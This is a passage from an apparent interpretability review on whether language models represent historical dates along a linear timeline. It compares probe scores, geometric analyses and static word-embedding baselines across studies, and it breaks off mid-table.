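| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 11 | 0.82 | 11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 7 | 0.84 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.75 | 4 | 0.61 | 2 |

For birth years in Llama-2-13B, two components reached 80% of the best score and four reached 95%. Heinzerling and Inui contrast this with PCA, which needed 50 to 100. They ran two controls, one with shuffled dates and one with random activations, and neither produced a usable probe. The controls were necessary because each activation has 5,120 numbers, more than five for every person, and a regression with that many inputs per person can fit almost any training labels.

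Comparing PLS's 7 components with PCA's 50 to 100 makes PLS look somewhat simpler than it is. PCA finds its directions without labels, so a probe on 50 components fits 50 weights to the dates. Each PLS component has 5,120 weights that depend on the dates, so seven components allow much more memorisation than seven weights would. The components combine into a single weighted sum of the activation, and a PLS probe therefore still reads the date along one year direction, as a ridge probe does.

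These scores are higher than Gurnee and Tegmark's, but the test was easier because it included only well-known people and used the model's own answers as labels.

All four models scored lower on death years than on birth years, by 0.07 to 0.14. Heinzerling and Inui do not explain the difference, and some of it may come from the lists. The published sample of ten death-year entries includes the *Star Trek* character Spock, who dies in 2263. One entry so far outside the normal range can account for a noticeable share of the squared error.

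For the birth years of well-known people, the choice of model family made more difference than nearly doubling the number of parameters. Llama-2-13B scores only 0.01 higher than Llama-2-7B, while Falcon 7B scores 0.14 lower than Mistral 7B, a model of the same size.

### Later models

The Llama 2 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Outside researchers can probe only models with public weights, so most follow-up work has used open models released after Llama 2.

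In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) studied the instruction-tuned models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took activations from questions that compare two people, such as whether one footballer was born before another. A PLS probe with five components predicted birth years with an R² above 0.8 in all three models. They tested death years only on Llama 3, with a similar result.

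They first removed everyone whose date the model got wrong. With its best prompt, Llama 3 gave the correct birth year for 72% of people, while Qwen2.5 did so for only 41%, so about three in five people were excluded from the Qwen2.5 test. A score above 0.8 therefore shows that a probe can read a date when the model can give it correctly, but is only weak evidence of how well the probe would date a random name.

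Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, fitted PLS probes to Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and to Qwen2.5 with 3 and 32 billion. In one experiment they trained a probe on birth years and used it to predict when people had started working, and then did the reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Spearman correlation rose quickly until about layer 10 of 32 and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found the same shape, but their plateau started at about half the depth instead of a third. The difference may arise because well-known names need less processing than the obscure ones on Gurnee and Tegmark's list, but the two studies also used different probes and scores.

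A good score is weak evidence of which date a probe reads. In the same experiment, a probe trained on the year people started working predicted their birth years better than a probe trained on birth years did. In the data that Takagi and colleagues collected from Wikidata, birth year has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the year people started working, across about 8,000 people, and 0.96 with death year, across about 12,600. A direction fitted to one of these dates will therefore predict the others well, whatever the model represents.

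Takagi and colleagues also found that the probe scored higher when the prompt asked for the fact than when it gave only the name. The average correlation was 0.82 with a question and 0.74 with the bare name in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.77 against 0.73 in Qwen2.5 32B. Gurnee and Tegmark had seen little or no change from a question. The results are hard to compare because Takagi and colleagues' averages combine years with place attributes such as area and elevation, and the scores for individual attributes vary by more than the gain from asking a question.

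Barenholtz's 2026 reanalysis uses the older Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, which he lists as a limitation because the strongest claims concern much larger models. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies written dates. It averages a model's activations for each year from 1990 to 2024, in three date formats and five languages, and fits a linear regression to test whether the years fall along a line. This is easier than dating a name, because the year is already in the text and the model only has to keep it in a readable form. Each language also supplies only 35 different years. With thousands of numbers per activation, an unpenalised regression could fit them exactly, so a high R² would be meaningful only for years left out of the fit.

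## Checking whether the years lie on a line or a curve

A linear probe can read the year accurately even when the years lie on a curve. Suppose a model placed the years 1900 to 2000 at equal steps around a half circle, with 1900 at the left end, 1950 at the top and 2000 at the right end. Each year would be further right than the one before, so a probe that reads only the horizontal position would put them in the correct order. Its R² would be 0.986, with a typical error of three and a half years.

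You cannot tell this half circle from a straight line by the score, but you can by the distances between years. On a line, 2000 is twice as far from 1900 as 1950 is. On the half circle it is only 1.41 times as far, because the distance is measured straight across the bend. The probe's errors are also evidence of the curve. Its prediction is nearly four years too late for 1975 and nearly ten years too early for 2000, and the errors before 1950 are reversed, with 1925 predicted too early and 1900 too late. The penalty in ridge regression also pulls predictions towards the average year, but it would make the prediction for 1975 too early, not too late.

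The most direct check is to reduce the activations with PCA and plot them. Several groups have done this with years written as words or digits, such as "1923", and most found a curve.

### How co-occurrence produces waves

Karkada and colleagues derive the curve mathematically for static embeddings, starting from a score for each pair of words. If p is how often two words appear together and q is how often they would do so by chance, the score is (p − q) ÷ ½(p + q). The score is 1 for two words that appear together three times as often as they would by chance, and 0 for two unrelated words.

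The theory assumes that the score for two dates depends only on the gap between them, so 1910 and 1920 score the same as 1980 and 1990. This holds fairly well in Wikipedia, where the score falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

Training then produces a vector for each word. Multiplying two words' vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives approximately the score of the pair. The principal components of these vectors are the patterns that change only in size when multiplied by the table of scores. An invented example with four seasons shows why such patterns are waves. Each season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.25 with the opposite season. Multiplying the table by a pattern replaces each season's value with a weighted sum of all four.

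| Pattern | Spring, summer, autumn, winter | After multiplying | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle a year | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75, 0 | × 0.75 |
| Two cycles a year | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 | × 0.25 |

Both waves keep their shape, but the slow wave keeps more of its size because its values in neighbouring seasons are similar and reinforce each other. Slow waves therefore become the largest components, and faster ones add finer detail.

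Years do not wrap around as seasons do, so Karkada and colleagues solve the two cases separately. For years, the components alternate between sine and cosine waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. The first component rises from the early years to the late ones, though it can flatten or turn back near the ends. The second has similar values at both ends and different values in the middle. The theory therefore predicts an open arch when these two components are plotted against each other, and a third component adds ripples to it.

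### Recovering the year from the waves

A linear probe has to rebuild a straight line from these waves. Take the years 1900 to 2020 and rescale them as x = (year − 1960) ÷ 60, so that x runs from −1 to 1. If the waves complete whole cycles over the range, the line is this sum:

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The cosine waves contribute nothing because they have the same value at equal distances before and after 1960. For 1990, where x is 0.5, the first sine wave alone gives 1998, and the first five together give 1993.

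Wave number n accounts for 6 ÷ (π²n²) of the variance in years. The first five waves account for 61%, 15%, 7%, 4% and 2%, so a probe that uses only those five has an R² near 0.89.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general limit on this error. For a scale of L equally spaced years and r components, the unexplained share of the variance for the best probe is at most

(12/π²) × L²/(L² − 1) × 1/(r − 1)

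The factor containing L is almost exactly 1 for a century of years. There are twice as many components as sine waves, because each sine wave comes with a cosine wave that the probe cannot use.

| Sine waves | Components | R² | Unexplained | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 39.2% | above 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.76 | 24.0% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.89 | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.94 | 5.8% | 6.4% |
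| 20 | 40 | 0.97 | 3.0% | 3.1% |

The formula agrees with the paper's summary that the error for a one-dimensional scale shrinks in proportion to 1/r. "Error" there means squared error. The typical error in years shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many components. For a two-dimensional map, even the squared error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√r.

The proof assumes a scale that wraps around, which makes its limit pessimistic for years. On such a scale 1900 follows 2020, and since every sine wave is zero at x = 1, the probe predicts 1960 for 2020. The paper derives no decoding limit for a scale with ends, but calculating one from its formula for the components of such a scale gives much better results. If the excess co-occurrence of two years drops to about a third of its size over a gap of six years, one sine wave explains 75% of the variance between 1900 and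 2020, and five explain over 98%. If that drop takes a gap of 60 years, one wave explains 95%. These figures assume that the vectors contain only the waves, so real embeddings should do worse.

### Tests on Wikipedia and on a language model

Karkada and colleagues built their embeddings from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, using the 25,000 most frequent words. Plots of pairs of components for the years 1700 to 2020 match the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. Those years co-occur with other words unusually often because Wikipedia has so many articles about them, which violates the theory's assumption that no year is special. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the components, but usually not their absolute sizes.

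To test how well years can be decoded, they repeatedly picked 60 years at random from 1900 to 2020, fitted a linear probe to their embeddings without a ridge penalty, and tested it on 60 others. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. With 60 components, the probe could fit the training years almost exactly, but its error on the test years spiked. A well-chosen ridge penalty removed the spike. The predicted rate was proved for a scale that wraps around, and years don't, so this match is weaker support for the theory than the shapes of the curves.

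The language model tested was Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt was "In the year" followed by a year, and the activation was recorded at the last token. The years again formed a curve similar to the predicted one. The distances between activations were also influenced by how Gemma splits a year into separate digits. The last token of 1735, 1835 and 1935 is "5", and the activations for these years resemble each other even though the years are a century apart. A plot of the top components can hide this effect, but it appears as bright stripes in a heatmap of the similarities between all pairs of years.

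### Years in more than one dimension

The theory describes years as a single quantity spread over several directions. Whether one year direction is the right description depends on what counts as a feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature irreducibly multi-dimensional if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. Their main example is days of the week on a circle. An arc of years cannot be split this way either, because its horizontal and vertical positions depend on each other. It therefore counts as multi-dimensional even though the year alone determines both positions.

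Engels and colleagues looked for such features using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped directions that tend to be active together and plotted the groups. In one group from GPT-2-small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the years of the twentieth century lay along an arc. They also tested whether models compute with these shapes, but only for days and months.

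In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) reanalysed these GPT-2-small activations and plotted three components instead of two. The years form a single curve that bends through all three. Days and months, which looked like circles in the earlier two-dimensional plots, also bend in the third component. Plotting only two components can therefore make a complicated curve look simple.

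To measure the order of the years, Modell and colleagues linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and computed the shortest route through these links from the average activation for 1900. The length of this route ranks the years almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. They also prove that, if the similarity between nearby years depends only on the gap between them, the length of curve between two years is proportional to the number of years separating them. On a curved timeline, this length is therefore the distance to compare with the gap in years. On the half circle from 1900 to 2000, the route along the curve to 2000 is twice as long as the route to 1950, but the straight-line distance is only 1.41 times as great.

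This is good evidence that GPT-2-small represents twentieth-century years in order, but a sparse autoencoder had already filtered the activations. A probe on the raw activations has to find the same curve among everything else they encode.

Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful to the network. Each layer computes many weighted sums, and if the years lie on a straight line, a weighted sum can produce only a straight-line function of the year. A probe can read the year itself from a simple arc, but a layer that needs the square of the year, or some other curved function, can get it from a weighted sum only if the curve extends into more directions. Karkada and colleagues found the same kind of curve in static embeddings, which have no later layers to benefit from it, so usefulness isn't needed to explain the basic shape. A language model may still use a shape that it first acquired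 from word statistics.

### Whether distant years are squeezed together

A timeline can be straight and still have uneven spacing. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a thousand years this gave a million ratings per model. They compared the ratings with three measures of distance:

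- The difference between the logarithms of the two years, as if they were ordinary numbers.
- The number of digits to change to turn one year into the other. By this measure 1999 and 2000 are far apart, because all four digits differ.
- The difference between the logarithms of each year's distance from 2025. If the two years fall on opposite sides of 2025, the logarithms are added instead.

The measure based on 2025 fitted the ratings best in most models, and the pattern was clearer in larger ones. By this measure, 2015 and 2020 are as far apart as 1525 and 1775, because in both pairs one year is twice as far from 2025 as the other. When Li and colleagues replaced the word "year" with "number" in the prompt, the ordinary logarithm usually fitted best, so the way models compare large numbers does not fully explain the effect.

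Li and colleagues fixed the reference point at 2025 instead of estimating it. A separate search for the stretch of years where neighbouring years seemed least alike gave a fairly clear answer for only five of the models. Those answers ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

The activations offer some evidence that neuron activity depends on a year's distance from a reference year. Roughly 0.7% to 1.7% of feed-forward neurons responded much more strongly to a number labelled as a year than to the same number labelled as a number. In several models, the average activity of the strongest of these neurons was lowest near one year and rose on either side of it. In Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation in this average for past years. That figure comes from the best-fitting layer, so a typical layer would fit less well.

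Uneven spacing reduces a linear probe's accuracy more than a gentle bend does. If an activation contained only the logarithm of the distance from 2025, a linear probe on the years 1525 to 2024 would reach an R² of only about 0.75, but its Spearman correlation would still be 1. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a reason to check whether the spacing between years is compressed.

Compression towards the present conflicts with the assumption that only the gap between two years matters. The conflict may come from differences in measurement. Karkada and colleagues examined vectors for years up to 2020, while Li and colleagues mainly examined models' answers to a question about similarity, and half the years in their range were in the future. Models rated future years as more alike than past ones, which is understandable because little text describes the 2300s. Repeating the ratings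 for 1700 to 2020 alone, and comparing them with distances between activations in the same models, would show how much of the conflict remains.

### Year words in five languages

Over a short period, the curve should look almost straight. If the years 1700 to 2020 formed a half circle, the years 1990 to 2024 would form an arc of about 20 degrees, which would bow outwards by only 4% of its length. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* covers the same 35 years, with dates written in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa.

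In two-dimensional plots of year activations from Alibaba's open model Qwen 3, the path from one year to the next is chaotic at the input and mostly reflects how the model splits dates into tokens. The paths for English, German and Chinese are straightening by layer 14 and nearly straight by layer 21, where the Hausa years remain in a bent cluster. The web collection that the study uses to compare languages has about 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa text, compared with 300 for English.

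Among the models tested, those whose dates were easier to read with a linear probe also answered more questions about dates correctly. The correlation between the probe's R² and accuracy was 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. In Arabic and Hausa, accuracy depended more on how badly the tokenizer split up the dates. These are correlations, as the paper acknowledges, and a model with more training text in a language could have both straighter years and better answers without one causing the other. R² is also a poor measure of straightness, since years on a half circle would score 0.986.

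An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, found a related curve for styles of writing. Activations for four eras of English and of Chinese, from Old to Modern, follow a bent path in each language, and the paper uses these paths for steering.

### From year words to names

In all these studies, the input either states the date or implies it through its style. For "Marie Curie", the model has to produce a date from what it learned about her, and the work on year words doesn't show that it represents that date on the same curve.

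Karkada and colleagues' theory also fits names less well than years. It assumes that the words differ mainly in their position in time. Historical figures also differ in occupation, country and fame, and these differences can account for the largest principal components, as differences between types of artwork did in Gurnee and Tegmark's PCA. Most of the figures would also not be in the 25,000-word vocabulary.

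The theory suggests one way names could acquire a position in time. After removing the co-occurrences between months, Karkada and colleagues found that ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while number words, which are not seasonal, did not restore it. Names might likewise get their position from surrounding words that belong to a period, even if they rarely appear next to a year or to each other. Word association alone would then produce an ordered curve, but the paper does not test this on people's names.

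The closest evidence comes from *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, which fits a curve to artwork dates in Llama-2-7B. For historical figures, a researcher could average the activations of everyone who died in the same decade, which would cancel much of the variation in occupation and country, and then measure the distances between decades as Modell and colleagues did for years. An easier test would be to plot a linear probe's average error against the date of death. If the probe's estimates are too late in the middle of the range and too early at both ends, or the reverse, that would point to a curve.

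## Comparing the probe with word associations alone

If Karkada and colleagues' theory extends to people's names, a linear probe should also find dates in static embeddings. Fitting the same probe to static embeddings of the same names gives a baseline for judging its score on the language model's activations.

### Maps and timelines from word counts

The idea goes back to *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, in which Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) hypothesised that newspapers write about neighbouring cities in similar contexts. They sampled three to five million words from each of three American newspapers and applied latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compresses a table of the words in each paragraph into 300 numbers per word. They then measured the similarity between the vectors for each pair of 50 large American cities and used multidimensional scaling to place similar cities close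 together in two dimensions.

One axis of this surface correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. These correlations are weak. When 28 students in Memphis marked positions on paper, the averages correlated with the true positions at more than 0.8. But the students had seen maps, while the program had received no coordinates. Its output also did not show which direction was north, so a person had to match the axes to the compass.

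Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues (2015), in *Time after Time in Words*, applied the same method to time, which makes their study a closer precedent for the year direction than the dating of documents. They measured association by how often two words appear within five words of each other in a trillion-word collection of web text, and also by LSA on a separate collection. For each measure, they arranged the words along a single line and compared their positions with the true order.

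| Items | Correlation, direct co-occurrence | Correlation, LSA |
|---|---|---|
| The years 1901 to 2000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Eight leaders of the Soviet Union | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Surnames of 37 US presidents | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The presidents are the most useful case. Counting how often their names appear together put them in poor chronological order, while LSA, which also compares the words around each name, gave a fairly good order. The two measures used different texts, which weakens the comparison, but the result fits the word association explanation. The names Polk and Fillmore can appear near the same 1840s vocabulary even if few sentences mention both. The fit used no dates, so the order cannot have come from the researchers' labels. Louwerse and colleagues had to drop repeated surnames such as Roosevelt and Bush, because a vector for a surname mixes everyone who has it.

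Using labelled data, the later paper *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015) showed that an ordinary regression on word vectors can retrieve numerical facts, such as a country's population, with reasonable accuracy. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared probes fitted to Word2Vec with probes fitted to five models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, using 3,527 cities. They measured how far each probe's error in kilometres fell below that of a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates.

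With a linear probe, Word2Vec reduced the error by 50%. Only the large version of BERT did better, at 56%. GPT-2, the only one of the five models trained to predict the next word, as Llama 2 was, came last at 36%. Typical errors were still thousands of kilometres.

Gurnee and Tegmark set aside the older work on word vectors because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their other objection, that Liétard and colleagues' models were too small, has held up reasonably well. Barenholtz found that the best averaged word vectors reach an R² of 0.59 on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B.

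### The baseline for year of death

Barenholtz represented each name as the average of its word vectors, so "Dante Alighieri" and "Alighieri Dante" would get the same 300 numbers. He then fitted ridge regression to these averages, using Gurnee and Tegmark's split of the names into training and test sets. He left out names with no word in the embedding's vocabulary, which removed 2% to 3% of the historical figures.

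| Representation | Text it learned from | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | About 100 billion tokens of Google News | 0.42 |
| fastText | Wikipedia and news | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.785 |

Averaged word vectors reach between half and three quarters of the language model's score. Word2Vec was trained on far more text than GloVe but did worse, probably because news articles contain little about people who died in the Middle Ages. Names alone also give some indication of when a person lived. Someone called Ptolemy probably lived long before someone called Kevin, and a probe can learn this from other people with those names in its training data.

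Half of the predictions from GloVe still miss by more than 175 years, nearly twice the median error for Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz regards the scores from static word vectors as a lower bound on what word associations can support, because the method is crude. For instance, GloVe ignores capitals, so its vector for "grant" mixes Ulysses S. Grant with research funding.

### What the input embeddings already contain

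A language model has its own static embeddings, the starting lists of numbers it looks up for each token at layer 0. Barenholtz fitted probes to these lists in two ways and then to the activations at each model's best layer.

| Input to the probe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, last token only | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Layer 0, average over all tokens of the name | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Best layer, last token | 0.70 | 0.78 |

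The last fragment of a name gives an R² of 0.31 because endings such as "-us" and "-ov" are more common in some places and periods than in others. Averaging over the whole name brings both models to about the level of GloVe. Since the two models are equal at this point, the difference between their final scores comes from their layers.

Barenholtz concludes that assembling names from several tokens does not explain the model's advantage over static embeddings. This is right if assembling a name means averaging its token embeddings, but such an average does not identify a person. "George Washington" and "George Washington Carver" share two words, so their averages are similar, although Washington died in 1799 and Carver in 1943. Working out which person a name refers to could still account for much of the model's advantage.

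### Vectors for identified people

Barenholtz tested this with entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate vector for each article in the English Wikipedia. It trains each vector to predict the words around links to the article and the articles it is linked with. The vectors for Washington and Carver therefore start out unrelated, and no network has to process their names. He matched the vectors to the historical figures by Wikidata identifier, then fitted and scored every representation on the matched names, 4,707 of which were in the test set.

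| Representation | R² | Median error in years |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of the words in the name | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 84 |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows come from the same text and training, so the rise from 0.65 to 0.80 is due to having a vector for the right person. With that vector, a fixed list of 300 numbers, Wikipedia2Vec does better than Pythia-2.8B. It does about as well as Llama-2-7B, with a 95% interval for the difference in R² of −0.04 to 0.05.

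Llama-2-7B and the entity vectors tie on R², but Llama-2-7B's median error in years is about a quarter smaller. It dates most people more precisely, but its dates for a minority are off by several centuries, and these errors remove its advantage in R².

### Removing what static vectors predict

Equal scores do not prove that two representations contain the same information. To find out how much of Llama-2-7B's date information overlaps with the static embeddings, Barenholtz subtracted the overlap:

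1. On the training names, he fitted a regression that predicts all 4,096 numbers in the activation from the 300 numbers in the averaged word vector.
2. He subtracted these predictions from the activations of every name, including the test names.
3. He fitted a new probe to the remainder and scored it on the test names.

The subtraction removed at most a third of the variation in the activations, but it cut the R² for year of death from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33, depending on the static embedding. For Pythia-2.8B, the R² fell from 0.70 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

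Subtracting that much from an activation might damage any probe, so Barenholtz ran two controls. In the first, he removed randomly chosen directions that accounted for the same share of the variation. In the second, he repeated the procedure with the static vectors assigned to the wrong people. The scores hardly changed in either case. The drop in scores therefore depends on removing what the static vectors predict about each person.

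The test cannot show that about 60% of the model's date information is mere word association. An invented case shows why. Suppose a model's activation is a single number, the exact year of death counted from 1650, which is a perfect timeline. Suppose also that the static vector is a single number, −1 for names that appear near older vocabulary and 1 for names that appear near newer vocabulary.

| Year of death | Static vector | Activation | Predicted from the static vector | Remainder | New probe's date |
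|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | −1 | −150 | −100 | −50 | 1600 |
| 1600 | −1 | −50 | −100 | 50 | 1700 |
| 1700 | 1 | 50 | 100 | −50 | 1600 |
| 1800 | 1 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 1700 |

The subtraction lowers the probe's R² from 1 to 0.2, even though the model had placed everyone on a timeline without error. The static vector roughly predicts dates, and therefore the timeline, so the subtraction removes the part of the timeline that the vector predicts.

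Ordinary regression without a penalty follows an exact rule here. The score that remains equals the score of the activations and the static vectors used together, minus the score of the static vectors alone. In the invented case, the static vector alone has an R² of 0.8, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In the real one, Barenholtz found that adding static vectors to the activations raises R² by at most 0.01, so the joint score is about 0.78. Subtracting the scores for GloVe and Word2Vec gives 0.28 and 0.36, close to the reported range. (Ridge penalties and the use of separate test names make the match approximate.)

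The size of the drop therefore follows from scores that Barenholtz had already measured, and a timeline, century labels and word associations would all produce about the same drop. The test does show that static vectors contain hardly any date information that the activations lack. A model improves on the static vectors mostly by putting more people in the right century.

### Objections to the baseline

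Barenholtz points out that the entity vectors have an unfair advantage because they are given each person's identity, while a language model has to infer it from a few tokens. He therefore presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to date people once the right person has been identified. Recognising who a name refers to is a substantial ability, but it is not evidence that the model contains a timeline.

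A more serious difficulty is that Wikipedia is both the training text for the entity vectors and the ultimate source of the names. Its article on the year 1321 links to Dante in a list of deaths, and his own article gives the year in its first lines. Training his entity vector to predict linked articles and nearby words may therefore tie it to the number 1321. The vector would then contain something close to the fact that he died in 1321, which would make word association hard to distinguish from attribute lookup.

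Removing the directions associated with year numbers and dates of death from the embeddings would show whether the baseline relies on the vocabulary of a period or on the dates themselves. Barenholtz did something similar for places. He removed the directions associated with country names from the GloVe vectors, and the R² for latitude fell by 0.095, from 0.47. Doing the same with matched sets of random words lowered it by 0.032 on average. Most of the information about latitude survived, so it did not depend on country names alone.

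The comparison also stops at 7 billion parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on Llama-2-70B reached 0.835 on the whole list of historical figures. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.04 higher on people with an entity vector than on the whole list. A similar gain would put Llama-2-70B near 0.87, well above the entity vectors' 0.80, so the tie with Llama-2-7B is unlikely to extend to the largest Llama 2 model. However, Wikipedia2Vec has only 300 numbers per person and was trained on one encyclopedia, so other static vectors might also score higher.

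Barenholtz did not run the baseline on artworks or headlines. Headlines would be an especially useful test because their words often indicate the year. If averaged word vectors scored close to the 0.564 that a probe on Llama-2-7B achieves, the probe's score would be weak evidence about the model.

A defender of the shared timeline could also accept all these numbers but deny that they are evidence against a grounded representation. If text statistics are ordered by time, a static embedding may contain a rough timeline, and a language model may contain a better one.

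### Dating whole texts with embedding models

Other studies use embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, or list of numbers. These neural networks process words in context, so they are not a baseline in Barenholtz's sense. Li and colleagues used three of them, from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, to check whether the uneven spacing of years in language models comes from the training text. The vectors for years cluster densely in the distant past and the distant future, and future years are especially alike, as in the language models' ratings. But Alibaba's embedding model is built on one of Alibaba's language models, so at least part of the agreement could come from shared training.

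Feuerstein and colleagues did more to try to rule out simpler explanations. They built their time axis for the State of the Union addresses from the three pairs of speeches furthest apart in time. They scored the resulting order with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

An apparent time axis might instead separate Republican from Democratic language, because the party in power changes over the years. The researchers therefore repeated the test on speeches from one party at a time.

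| Speeches, 1988–2019 | τ, voyage-lite-01 | τ, OpenAI ada-002 |
|---|---|---|
| All presidents | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Republican presidents | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Democratic presidents | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The order holds within each party, so party language cannot explain it. The results are rough, since each party has only about 16 speeches, and which party is easier to date depends on which of the two embedding models is used. The comparison within parties also does not control for the vocabulary of the period.

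A second set of tests used world news from one newspaper, from May 2020 to October 2025, with one averaged vector per day. Feuerstein and colleagues chose days at random, sorted them into early and late groups by date, and used the two groups to define an axis. This axis ordered the other days far better than one made by assigning the random days to groups without regard to date, so not just any axis through the vectors would work. But it worked best close to the days that defined it and failed to extend to dates outside their range. They conclude that the axis follows changes in the content of the news instead of a "universal, abstract" dimension of time. This is much closer to word association than their general claims about grounded representations suggest.

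They also masked years, events and people's names in the texts, and report that the order still emerged. They call these results preliminary and give no figures. Even if the result were strong, the masked texts would still contain ordinary words such as "internet" and "lockdown", which can hint at the date. The missing comparison is an average of GloVe vectors over the same masked texts. If the averages put the texts in nearly the same order, vocabulary would be enough to explain the result. If they did much worse, the embedding model would be using information that a list of words does not contain.

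## Testing whether the probe reads a timeline or only a century label

A model needs only a century label to place someone in the right century. On the attribute lookup reading, the probe's weights would put the centuries in order. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection to their own result, using countries as the example. If the model had a yes-or-no feature for each country, a latitude probe could use the latitude of each country's centre as the weight of its feature and predict that latitude for every place in the country.

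Very few labels would be enough to reach the published scores. Barenholtz calculated the R² of a predictor that uses only a historical figure's group and always outputs that group's average year of death.

| Information used | R² for year of death |
|---|---|
| True era (before 500, 500 to 1400, after 1400) | 0.80 |
| True century | 0.996 |
| Probe on GloVe | 0.50 |
| Probe on Llama-2-7B | 0.78 |

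A predictor using three perfect labels would have a higher R² than the probe on Llama-2-7B. Knowing everyone's exact year of death would raise a predictor's R² by only 0.004 over knowing the century. R² on this list therefore gives almost no information about whether a model represents dates more finely than by century.

### Removing one century at a time

If a probe relies on century labels and its training data include nobody who died in the seventeenth century, ridge regression leaves the weight of that century's feature at zero. The probe then predicts roughly the average training date for everyone who died in that century. If the dates on the list were evenly spaced, the average proximity error would be about 0.38.

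For each century, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a probe without the people who died in that century, then used it to date those people. They held out artworks by decade, headlines by year and places by country in the same way. The table gives the average proximity error with the group in the training data, then without it.

| List (group removed) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
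| Historical figures (a century) | 0.129 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.126 | 0.115 → 0.119 |
| Artworks (a decade) | 0.147 → 0.158 | 0.141 → 0.152 | 0.105 → 0.122 |
| Headlines (a year) | 0.258 → 0.264 | 0.223 → 0.235 | 0.182 → 0.200 |
| Places worldwide (a country) | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.068 → 0.156 | 0.071 → 0.164 |

For historical figures, the error rose by only 0.004. Each decade after 1150 holds about 0.9% of the list, so this is roughly two more years of error. Labels that match the centuries exactly cannot explain such a small increase. The objection is stronger for places, where removing a country more than doubled the error.

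Labels that span more than one century could still explain this result. Suppose the model has a feature for "early modern" that is on for everyone who died between 1500 and 1800. A probe fitted without the seventeenth century would learn the feature's weight from people who died in the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, whose average year of death is about 1650. It would then date every seventeenth-century person to about 1650, with a typical error of only 25 years, even though the model does not represent the order of years within the period. Gurnee and Tegmark call their result weak evidence and acknowledge that the model could still use a hierarchy of yes-or-no features if its boundaries do not follow countries or decades.

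### Removing two centuries or more

Barenholtz removed larger blocks by dividing the historical figures into five periods of about 7,000 people each, fitting a probe on four and dating the people in the fifth. With random splits, the probe on layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.78 and a median error of 101 years. With whole periods removed, the R² pooled over all predictions fell to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, and was 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B and below zero for GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors. He concluded that no representation he tested generalises well to a missing period.

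The median errors for each period give more mixed evidence. The last column is a rough estimate, not from the paper, of the median error from always guessing the average date of the training names. It assumes deaths are evenly spaced within each of the four later periods and that the earliest period averages about AD 700, which fits the spread of the whole list.

| Period removed | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B | Always the average date |
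|---|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 | about 800 |
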